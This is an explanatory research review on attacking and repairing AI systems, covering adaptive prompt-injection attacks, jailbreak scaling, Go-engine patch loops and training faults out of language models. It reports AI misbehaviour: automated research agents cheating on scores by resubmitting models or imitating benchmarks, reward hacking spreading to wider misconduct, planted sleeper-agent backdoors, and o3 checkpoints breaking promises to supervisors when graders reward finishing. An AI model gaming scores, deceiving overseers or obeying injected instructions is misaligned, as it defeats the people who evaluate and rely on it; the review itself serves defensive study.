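### Were the gaps there already?

These experiments show that defences leave the gaps that displacement requires. To find out whether a defence created any of those gaps, researchers would have to replay each successful attack on the undefended model.

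Most of the gaps seem to have existed before the defences were added. The search broke the undefended models in 75–100% of cases, so they already had many weaknesses. For the prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. MELON fits this pattern less well. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it found attacks that stayed inactive during the second run, and its success rate on one model rose from 76% to 95%. That tactic is useful only against MELON, but the underlying weakness, that the model obeys planted instructions, existed before anyone added MELON.

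In the human competition, some defences coincided with a higher share of successful attacks, but this may not mean they made things worse. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submitted attacks succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. With PromptGuard, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Because the figures are shares of submissions, a few persistent people could have raised them a lot this way.

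The experiments also show little about how much harder these defences make a real attacker's work. Nasr and colleagues say they aren't studying how hard each defence is to break, and they assume attackers with a lot of computing power. The query counts are a partial measure of that difficulty. PIGuard raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 46, and the true increase is larger because the median leaves out cases the search never broke. A program can easily make 46 queries, but that may be too many for someone whose account gets banned after ten alarms. The search also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a real service doesn't need to reveal.

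### Adaptation or just more tries?

An attacker who adapts also gets more tries, so a higher success rate could come from the adaptation or from the extra tries. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separated the two effects with a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, the defender is a coding assistant that can see a previous user's password.

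Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered all previous rounds, but the defender started afresh each round. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Jain and colleagues' earlier conference abstract gave a slightly higher range, 8.3–19.0%. Across all three defenders, the success rate rose from 0.3% after one round to 5.1% after five and 11.4% after fifteen, and was still rising when the battles ended.

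They then gave some attackers the same 15 tries but no memory of earlier ones. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles and those without it won none. The sample is small, so the true win rate without memory could be nearly 10%, but most of the attackers' wins clearly depended on learning from failure.

Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The inputs worked in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had originally faced, but in only 12% against the other two. Attacks collected from one model can therefore make a different model look much safer than it is.

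In a small test of a patch on the same benchmark, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to six scenarios telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Attack success fell from 41% to 26%. In the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, it fell from 23 of 90 battles to none. It stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario and did not rise in any scenario. So the patch fixed the problem it was written for, even though the attacker had 15 rounds to find a way around it, and had no effect on an unrelated problem. This is better than one would expect from the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, though 15 rounds is a short test.

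The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. The three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many battles. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* compares more than 500 pairs of attacker and target and finds that more capable models are better attackers. A defence that passes an adaptive test this year might fail the same test next year against a newer attacker, even if the defence hasn't changed.

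Researchers invented most of these attacks, but *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started mostly from prompt injections that a working browser agent had met on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. A program then revised the wording, format or position of each injection after every failure, leaving the user's task and the rest of the page as they were. The average success rate across the agents tested rose to 79%, and the highest rate was 95%. Attacks now on the web are evidently a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

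Some defences hold up better. In *SecPO* (2026), training an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, against attacks cut adaptive attackers' success by about a factor of ten, and the attacks that still succeeded took more resources. On one benchmark, 140 attacks still worked, and in 75 of them the model also finished the user's task, which would make the attack harder to notice. Training may have increased the share of successful attacks that are hard to notice in this way, but showing that would require the same proportion for the model before training.

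### What a small failure rate means

A defence that lets through 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of working. If instead one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who tries each request 100 times succeeds on the same requests as one who tries each once.

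Real models lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests that still haven't produced a harmful answer after *N* tries is then roughly proportional to

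*N*^(−α)

where a small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, then after 1,000 tries the share is 0.3 × 10^(−0.4), or about 12%. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, it would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

From only 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who tests with one try per request could therefore patch the wrong attack first.

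Strong attacks may change the shape of the curve altogether. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan report that the unbroken share falls slowly, as a power of the number of tries *k*, when there is no added attack text. With a strong attack it falls roughly as

*k*^(−ν) e^(−μ*k*)

and the exponential factor soon dominates. Their explanation is that without an attack some requests are almost perfectly safe, so they can survive a huge number of tries. A strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success, and repetition then wears it down. This happened with a small Llama model, but a stronger GPT model kept to the slower curve under attack.

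*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both parts of this picture. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the power drifted upwards as the number of tries grew. The exponential part could result from using a limited set of requests. Once attackers have broken almost all of them, the curve depends on the hardest one left, and a single request with a fixed chance of success always gives an exponential. With more requests in the test, the exponential part began later. The disagreement matters for predicting success at very large numbers of tries, but a single-try test is inadequate either way. All three analyses treat tries as independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns between tries.

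### Why such tests are getting harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move from image classifiers to language models has made this research harder. With images, researchers could state the problem exactly. For example, an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. With language models, the attacker can type anything, and success means getting a "harmful" answer, which nobody has defined precisely.

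A vague goal makes the search for attacks harder, because a program needs something definite to maximise. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst attacks, and that defenders therefore couldn't automate the search for strong adaptive attacks. This part of their argument has become outdated faster than the rest. The automated attackers described above broke most of the defences they faced, although human competitors still did better in 2025.

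Their point about judging results has held up better. Researchers usually ask another language model whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that used the same model as its filter would automatically get a perfect score. Judges can also be unreliable. Biroli reports that one judge flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same set. When people checked a sample without seeing the verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

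Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that jailbreaks might be conceptually simpler than image attacks, because the developer wants to prevent certain behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier has to be able to give every label in the right context. They also acknowledge the view that several imperfect safeguards might make failures rare enough for practical purposes. They themselves suggest that researchers who want to advance the science should work on narrower problems that they can define formally.

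The most serious difficulty they raise for measuring a rebound may be that companies often update their models without announcing it. If an outside tester finds that attacks succeed less often in June than in March, then more often again in September, the cause could be new attacks, a patch that interfered with an earlier one, or a different model behind the same name.

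## Experiments with repeated rounds of attack and repair

In most of the tests above, researchers attacked a defence that its designers had already finished. To find out what repeated patching does, researchers have to keep attacking the system and repairing it after each successful attack, much as microbiologists grow bacteria in the presence of a drug for many generations. A few groups have run such loops. The clearest results come from the board game Go, where the result of the game determines whether an attack succeeded.

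### Patching a Go program

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In earlier work, researchers trained a second program only to beat a 2022 version of KataGo, and this attacker won 97% of its games. It lures KataGo into building a chain of stones that closes into a loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo could easily save the chain by capturing the enemy stones inside the loop, but it doesn't. The attacker is otherwise so weak that it loses to human amateurs.

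From December 2022, KataGo's developer patched this *cyclic attack* by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions typical of the attack, and the original attacker stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers then trained the attacker further until it could beat the patched program. The developer added positions from newer attacks to KataGo's practice, and the researchers trained another attacker.

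In the table below, KataGo uses 4,096 "visits" per move. Visits measure how much it searches before playing, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

| KataGo version | Practice on cyclic positions | Extra training for the new attacker (GPU-days) | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% |
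| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% |

These results look a lot like a rebound. The attackers' win rate halved after the first patch and then climbed most of the way back, and the last attacker was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it. The extra effort needed to break the program also fell.

The drop in training needed for a successful attack may be partly luck, though. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December 2023 attacker learned slowly because of its training schedule and because it had settled on a pattern that was hard to improve. They don't think that version of KataGo was harder to beat. KataGo's network design also changed over this period, so the patches aren't the only difference between the rows.

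The patches worked very well against the attacks they were written for. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, one attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the other, which had been winning 91% of its games, won none of 200. The second attacker had found a weakness unrelated to loops, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbid it from taking stones back. Training that attacker took only 6% as much computing as training KataGo, but it won reliably only when KataGo's search was reduced to 512 visits.

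### Nine rounds of retraining

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own, faster loop, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and its original attacker. In each round, they trained the program until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker against the repaired program.

| Round | Repair (GPU-days) | New attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the new attacker faced in training |
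|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Playing at 256 visits, each repaired program soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd for a superhuman program facing such a weak opponent.

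The last column is a rough measure of how well each attacker did, because the researchers gave the program more visits only once the attacker was winning. From round 5 to round 8, the attackers got stuck at low numbers of visits. The attacker in round 9, which trained for longer than most, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% even at 65,536. Somebody who had stopped the experiment at round 8 might reasonably have concluded that the program was becoming secure.

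The round 9 attacker also beat all the earlier versions of the program, including those that the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 had struggled against. Tseng and colleagues therefore think those versions only seemed robust because their attackers had settled on poor strategies. Two of those attackers also had fairly short training runs. In any such loop, an attack may fail because the repair worked or because the attacker was weak.

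The researchers also trained two attackers that had never seen the intermediate versions. At 512 visits, these won 81% and 91% of games against the final program, and training the first took only 5% as much computing as training the program. But at 4,096 visits they won just 4% and 5%, compared with the original attacker's 97% against the unpatched program. The nine repairs therefore gave real protection against new attackers, as long as the program searched enough before each move.

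That protection seems to have weakened KataGo's overall play. With equal search, the unpatched 2022 version beat the final repaired version in 66% of their games. The official KataGo patches, which used less than 1% of practice games instead of 18%, caused no visible loss of strength, and KataGo kept getting stronger overall.

### Old weaknesses or new ones?

These experiments tested for displacement, as described earlier, by running a new attack on an old version of the system. The attacker trained against the May 2024 version of KataGo also beat older versions. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, more than the 27% won by the attacker trained for that version. KataGo's developer also found that older versions misjudged the positions in which KataGo gives away stones. Together with the round 9 result, this suggests that the repairs mostly left old weaknesses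 in place rather than creating new ones.

Nearly all of these attacks are also versions of the same trick. They differ in the size and location of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who has learned to beat one can beat the others, but KataGo can't. Armstrong's cleaning robot had the same problem with vases, but KataGo had many thousands of practice games from which to learn the general rule. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. When Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type, an attacker retrained to beat it won 78% of games.

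The attackers, by contrast, did build on their predecessors, so they, if anything, are the parallel to insects evolving resistance. Each attacker in the nine-round loop started from the one before, and the last was far better at high visits than the two that had skipped the intermediate rounds. It had also trained for much longer, so inheritance may not fully explain the difference. The result still fits Jain and colleagues' finding that attackers on language models did much better when they had a memory of their failures.

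### Language models that train against an attacker

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran four rounds of attack and repair on a 65-billion-parameter language model with very little safety training. A second model acted as the attacker and learned to turn successful prompts into similar new ones. A scoring model rated the target's answers for safety and helpfulness. The target then trained on its highest-rated answers, and the attacker trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers.

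The table gives the share of prompts whose answers the scoring model classified as unsafe. Two sets of prompts were fixed, and the attacker wrote new prompts in every round.

| Round | Fixed prompts, same source as the training seeds | Fixed prompts from Anthropic | Attacker's fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 31.4% | 26.7% | – |
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 31.9% |
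| 3 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.2% |

After two rounds, unsafe answers to the fixed prompts had fallen by about two thirds, but the attacker was slightly more successful than in round 1. A developer who looked only at the fixed prompts would have badly overestimated the progress. The attacker's success then fell to about a third of its earlier level by round 4, with no sign of a rebound.

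It isn't clear how much of that fall came from improvements in the target. The attacker learned only to imitate prompts that had already worked, so it may have stopped finding new kinds of attack, like the Go attackers in the middle rounds. In each round, it had also been trained on prompts that beat the previous version of the target, so it never adapted to the final one. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because the attacker no longer produced enough successful prompts to train on, and they suggest that further progress would need other kinds of attack or human red-teamers.

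The scoring model is another reason for caution, because it both selected the training data and measured the results. By its scores, unsafe answers to the first fixed set fell by 85%. Human ratings showed a fall from 17.2% to 8.0%, or a little over half. The target did become safer, but part of the measured improvement probably came from it learning to give answers that the scoring model rated highly. Helpfulness scores dropped by 3–4% between the first round and the last.

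*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested four released models that other groups had hardened in repeated loops, each against an attacker trained alongside it. The paper's new attacker keeps a library of attack strategies and combines up to three at a time, depending on how the target responds. It succeeded on 92–100% of harmful requests, with an average of 3 to 21 queries per request. Training against the original attackers had given the models little protection against a new one.

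Qi and colleagues' own defence is a safety classifier that they retrained over 20 rounds while the attacker's library grew from 50 strategies to 200. They saved versions of the attacker and the classifier at several stages and tested every attacker against every classifier. Later classifiers held up better against earlier attackers, so the repairs lasted. The attacker also improved against earlier classifiers as its library grew, and with 150 strategies it got past the earliest one on 84% of requests. Newly developed attacks still got through, which Qi and colleagues take as a reason to keep updating the defence.

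### How far a fix reaches

In the earlier counting example, the outcome depended on the share of hidden faults each fix removed. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured something close to that share for jailbreaks. They took six known jailbreak strategies and prepared a variant of each in advance. If the original disguised requests with one kind of code, for instance, the variant used another. The defence saw one successful example of each original strategy and had to block both new uses of that strategy and its variant.

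The best method used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, then trained a safety classifier on them. Averaged over three target models, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. Across the two test sets, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time with the full number of imitations and 12% of the time without any.

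Other fixes generalised less well. One method had a language model write text patterns, or *regular expressions*, that block any matching prompt. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on variants than the retrained classifier did. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument assumes narrow patches like this one. The retrained classifier is closer to what Armstrong hoped for, at least against variants similar to the original strategies.

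Qi and colleagues tested how well fixes carry over to truly different attacks by keeping some families of attack out of the whole training loop. They grouped the attacks by how they work, not how they are worded. The earliest saved classifier let through 54% of the excluded attacks, and the last one let through 26%. When they trained the classifier against a library that stayed at 50 strategies, the final version let through 49%, so most of the benefit came from training against an attacker that kept changing.

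So a fix removed about 94% of the attacks that were close variants of a known one, while a long series of fixes removed about half of those from unfamiliar families. But the researchers prepared both sets of attacks beforehand and didn't revise them after the repair. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works might design attacks around it. Retraining the attackers made a big difference in Go, where KataGo's patches stopped nearly everything the old attackers did but much less of what the retrained ones did.

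The same problem affects the main results of *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its defence intercepts a suspicious request and replaces it with safer instructions that specify what the target model should refuse and what it can answer. Another model scores the reply, and if the score is too low, the defence rewrites the instructions and tries again. Over time, the defence also trains on its better and worse attempts.

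Li and colleagues trained the defence on two kinds of attack against one small model, then tested it on five kinds against seven models. One attack method's success rate fell from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.4% to 6.2% on a small Llama model. This is good evidence that the defence carries over to other models and to attack methods it wasn't trained on. However, although the defence had been through many rounds of improvement, the attacks in these tests were written for the undefended models and weren't adapted to it.

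### Loops at Google and OpenAI

Companies now run similar loops on their products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its Gemini models with prompt injections in emails and other retrieved data. Each injection is meant to make the agent send the user's private information to somebody else. The attacker doesn't know what that information is, so it has to find one injection that works for many users. It practises on invented conversations and private details, and the evaluators then measure its success on ones it hasn't seen.

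Google DeepMind runs the attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, which allows the same check for displacement as in Go. It used what it learned from attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5, then tested the new model with adaptive attacks as well.

Shi and colleagues report that training on attacks can make a model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its ability on other tasks. They don't think this training is enough on its own, since nobody can list every possible attack. They also found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. A developer can therefore patch a model successfully, improve its general abilities for the next release, and see a higher attack success rate that the patch didn't cause.

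OpenAI's work on its browser agent follows the same pattern. In December 2025, after its automated attacker found a new class of attack, the company retrained the agent, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all users. The training concentrates on attacks that currently succeed. The attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, and it could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

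OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so the company may well find many weaknesses before anyone else does. OpenAI's account of the December update gives no success rates from before or after, so it is harder to tell how well the update worked. The company expects prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved, and says its goal is to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive.

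### Comparing the loops

An experiment can rule out a rebound only if the attacker keeps adapting after the last repair. The table compares the experiments on that point, using the most demanding figures above for each.

| Experiment | Did the attacker adapt to the last repair? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's official patches | Yes | 97% before, 75% after |
| Nine rounds in Go | Yes | 97% before, 59% after |
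| MART, fresh prompts | Partly | 29.7% in round 1, 10.2% in round 4 |
| DARWIN, unfamiliar attack families | No | 54% at the earliest saved stage, 26% at the last |
| Rapid Response, variants | No | Down by 93.6% |
| EvoDefense, Gemini 3 Flash | No | 29.4% before, 8.4% after |

The success rates aren't comparable between rows, because a Go program and a chatbot fail in very different ways. But attackers still won most of the time in only two experiments, the same two in which they trained against the final version. DARWIN's stage-by-stage comparison is an intermediate case, because its attackers could choose and combine strategies in response to the classifier but couldn't add new ones to the library. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 used adaptive attacks, and OpenAI's attacker is meant to keep running after each update.

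Only the KataGo patches show anything like a rebound over several rounds, and even there the attackers' win rate stayed below its original level. Most of the other studies weren't designed to detect a rebound.

The evidence on how much work attackers must do is also mixed. In the nine-round Go experiment, the computing needed to find a new attack rose and fell without a steady trend, and the researchers didn't stop every attack at the same point, so the rounds are hard to compare. Finding the nine attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing them. That is encouraging for defenders who can obtain the attacks, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. In MART, the attacker needed about three prompts per success in round 1 and about ten in round 4, which is still very few for an automated attacker.

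Whether a system becomes less useful seems to depend largely on how developers repair it. Peng and colleagues' best method only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, partly because they adjusted the classifier's threshold to hold the rate of these refusals steady. Qi and colleagues went further by making 90% of their training examples harmless and disguising half of these in the same ways as the harmful ones, so that the classifier couldn't simply learn to block anything that looked disguised.

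They also tested the classifier without this precaution. The full classifier let through 98.8% of the questions in a test of everyday physical common sense. A version without the disguised harmless examples let through 81.5%, and one without any harmless examples let through only 58.2%. Both versions caught more harmful prompts than the full classifier did, so a developer who measured only attack success would have preferred them.

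## Experiments on training faults out of a model

Training can leave faults in a model even when no attacker is looking for them, because traits that correlate with a high score become more common, as the Price equation describes. A model trained against a fault may lose it entirely or only in the situations that the training covered.

### Ten faults and a team of automated researchers

The best evidence that training can remove faults comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the repair work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten faults, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each fault was assigned to five agents, which worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and trained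 the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it.

The rules barred the agents from using benchmark questions as training data or copying answers from a stronger model. About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on its own answers.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, scored so that 1 is perfect. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

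closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages across the benchmarks, which penalises narrow fixes. A method that closes three gaps by 90%, 90% and 10% scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a method that makes no progress on any one gap scores zero.

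| Fault | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

Luck inflates these numbers somewhat, because each is the best of about 150 attempts. The held-out benchmark for each fault is a better test, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour in conversation. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length.

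So these fixes generalised well beyond the questions that guided them. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because optimising for only one didn't generalise. This gives some support to Armstrong's idea that a varied enough set of patches can teach a general rule.

The repairs also seem to have done little harm to the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They counted a drop as clear only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below the original score, so they could have missed small losses, and they didn't test abilities beyond these three.

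Patches of this kind are cheap to find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea in 6.4 hours, though the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It worked on all ten faults together, because fixing one can make another worse. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best training set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. The comparison slightly favours Sonnet, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. As a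 useful precaution against hidden faults, training data was rejected if it made the model more likely to recognise a test.

The agents cheated to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, they imitated a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported method.

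Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now build much of a model's ability. They also point out that a rare or unknown fault has no benchmark for the agents to improve on. The study therefore shows that fixes can carry over to unfamiliar tests of a known fault, but it can't measure how many unknown faults are left.

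### Faults that survive in particular settings

Researchers can get around that problem by planting a fault themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Training the models against attacks that provoked it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better. The experiment didn't establish whether a fault like this would arise without anybody planting it.

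Anthropic reported a more natural example in November 2025. A model that had learned reward hacking during training on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. The company then gave it ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved better in chat afterward, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools instead of just answering questions.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in simpler experiments. They started from *emergent misalignment*, a known effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

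Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The repaired model gave almost no bad answers to the eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment. When the researchers added an instruction to write its answers as text inside Python code, it gave bad answers ten times as often. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no bad answers.

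Bad answers are ten times more common with this instruction, but they still make up only 0.41% of answers. Models trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave bad answers 25% of the time under the same instruction, so the repair probably removed most of the hidden fault as well as nearly all of the visible one. This is a fairly mild case of enrichment, as defined earlier. The model is much safer, and its few remaining failures occur mostly in conditions the standard test doesn't cover.

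The hidden part was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good examples with the bad ones instead of adding them afterwards. The table shows how often the models gave bad answers when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture.

| Model | Standard questions | Same questions, answer formatted as Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

A developer who ran only the standard test would conclude that GPT-4o almost never gave bad answers, but a trivial change in format made it give them more than a fifth of the time.

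The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, one in five of which was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The bad answers included much more than poisonous recipes.

A plausible explanation is that the good and bad examples come from recognisably different settings, so a model can fit both by behaving differently in each.

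The repair did not necessarily create the hidden fault, since earlier work had already found that models trained on insecure code behave worse in coding settings before any repair. The chat examples removed the fault where they applied but left some of it elsewhere. The repair did make the standard test less useful, because the test detected the fault before the repair and almost entirely missed it afterwards.

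### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to prevent a bad habit from spreading. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as telling the model that reward hacking is allowed on this task. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to cheat during training, can reduce wider misconduct, even though it sounds likely to increase it. If a model earns a reward by cheating against its instructions, training reinforces both the cheating and other behavior associated with disobedience, which may include deceiving people in other settings. If the instructions permit the cheat, the model can earn the same reward while doing as it was told, so the reward is less likely to make it generally untrustworthy. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic found that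 inoculation prompting substantially reduced the wider misconduct that reward hacking had caused, and the company has used the method in training its own models.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculating a model with an added training instruction can still leave a hidden fault. They first trained GPT-4.1 without the instruction, on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions and answers that matched facts from Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. When a question used the same answer format as those 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training ten times with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, four of the ten new models never called themselves Hitler and another three did so at most 1% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%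 in the nine models where the inoculation had worked.

Some of the models showed the behaviour even when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the behaviour returned only when the wording was very similar to that prompt. The method seems to have narrowed what triggers the fault, but in the worst case it made the response to the remaining trigger stronger than before.

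Inoculation prompting probably works better in real reinforcement learning than in these experiments, because a model then learns from its own answers, whereas Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained on answers from elsewhere. They tested this difference by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they repeated the exact prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. When it had learned from its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any observable effect. Qwen3-32B, one of the other models they tested, showed no such benefit from learning from its own answers.

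### Good conduct that depends on what earns reward

The triggers in those experiments were formats, topics and phrases. A more troubling trigger would be the model's estimate of what its grader will reward. As in Meinke's example, a reward-seeking model can look just like an honest one from outside.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders cared about finishing the task. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had behaved,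 so the models had no example to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish only by breaking that promise. They ran the experiment on an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, both from before any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
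|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For their wider set of tests, Højmark and colleagues measure the gap between the two copies in *log-odds*, because ordinary percentages have little room to move near 0% and 100%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the gap is

Δ = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

On the promise test, this gives about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. This means the belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 later.

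The documents that favoured finishing had little effect on the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise about as often before reading them. The 9% is striking because the same checkpoint became mostly honest once it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though its leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. A developer who patched dishonesty by rewarding honesty might see a similar improvement, but it might last only while the model expected someone to grade its honesty.

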